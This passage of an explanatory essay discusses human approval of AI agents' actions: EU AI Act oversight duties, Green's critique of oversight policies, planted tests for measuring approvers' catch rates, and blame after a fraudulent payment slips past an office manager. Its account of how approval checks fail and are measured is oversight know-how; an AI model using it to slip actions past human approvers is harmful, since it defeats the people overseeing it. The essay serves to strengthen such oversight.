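When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

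"High-risk" covers AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, and AI used for a list of sensitive purposes, including hiring, education, credit and policing. An agent that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk, but one that pays a small company's invoices probably isn't.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

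Article 14's provision on automation bias is weaker than it sounds because knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it, as Parasuraman and Manzey found. The article also sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't mention planted tests. A company could satisfy much of it with a good manual, a clear screen and a stop button, although a regulator could ask how the company knows its oversight is effective.

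### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that these policies can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world, including the EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. Most of that research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies require. They accept wrong advice, and when they overrule an algorithm they often make the decision worse.

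Green then argues that ineffective oversight is worse than useless because it makes a faulty system look acceptable. His example is a Wisconsin court case about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The state's supreme court was concerned about errors and bias in such programs, but it let judges use COMPAS in sentencing as long as they also used their own discretion. Green objects that if the court didn't trust COMPAS, it should have kept the program out of sentencing until it improved. The owner of the example company might similarly connect an unreliable agent to the bank because the office manager has to approve each payment, even though he would never have let the agent make payments alone.

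Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the rules could require evidence that the oversight works. Green proposes that a government agency include this evidence in a written justification for using an algorithm, which the public would have to review and approve before the agency could start.

Planted tests could supply some of that evidence. A regulator who wants 95% confidence that approvers catch at least 90% of a certain kind of harm could require them to catch 29 planted actions in a row, because approvers with a lower catch rate would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 29. Someone independent of the company would have to choose the actions, since the company could otherwise pass by planting obvious ones.

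This answers Green's objection only in part. He also holds that some systems are so unfair or so badly suited to a decision that nobody should use them, however good the oversight is. He wrote about algorithms that advise officials, whereas someone approving an agent's actions often has a plain fact to check, such as an account number, which makes the task easier to do well and to test.

### Blame after an incident

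When a fraudulent payment gets through, the log records that the office manager clicked "approve". Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, calls someone in the office manager's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who chose it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

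Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his picture. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly but holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they had put the system into use.

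An inquiry at the example company should therefore look beyond the click. A commentary on FedScoop, a news site about government technology, points out that a reviewer may lack the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge a system. The owner can turn that into questions:

- **Workload:** How many requests did the office manager answer that day, how many were waiting, and what other work did she have?
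- **Information:** What exactly did the request show, and could anyone have recognised the fraud from it?
- **Time:** How long would a proper check have taken, and did she have that long?
- **Authority:** Could she have refused or stopped the agent without getting into trouble, and what happened the last time she did?
- **Earlier decisions:** Who gave the agent access to the bank, and what did that person know about her catch rate?

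To answer the first three questions, the owner needs a record of the request as it appeared on her screen, the queue, and the time she spent. He should save these at once, because an update may change the display, and people who know about the fraud will find it hard to imagine missing it.

The owner can also show the same request to several colleagues, mixed with ordinary ones and at a similar pace, without telling them why. If most of them approve it, replacing the office manager is unlikely to stop the next fraud. If he already knew from testing that she caught about 60% of planted actions, he had accepted that about four in ten harmful requests would get through, and he can't fairly treat one of them as her personal failure.

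She may still have done something wrong. If she copied the four digits from the forged email instead of ringing Northgate, she skipped a check she knew she had to make. The inquiry should then find out whether she skipped the check once or every day, and whether anyone had allowed her the three minutes the call takes.
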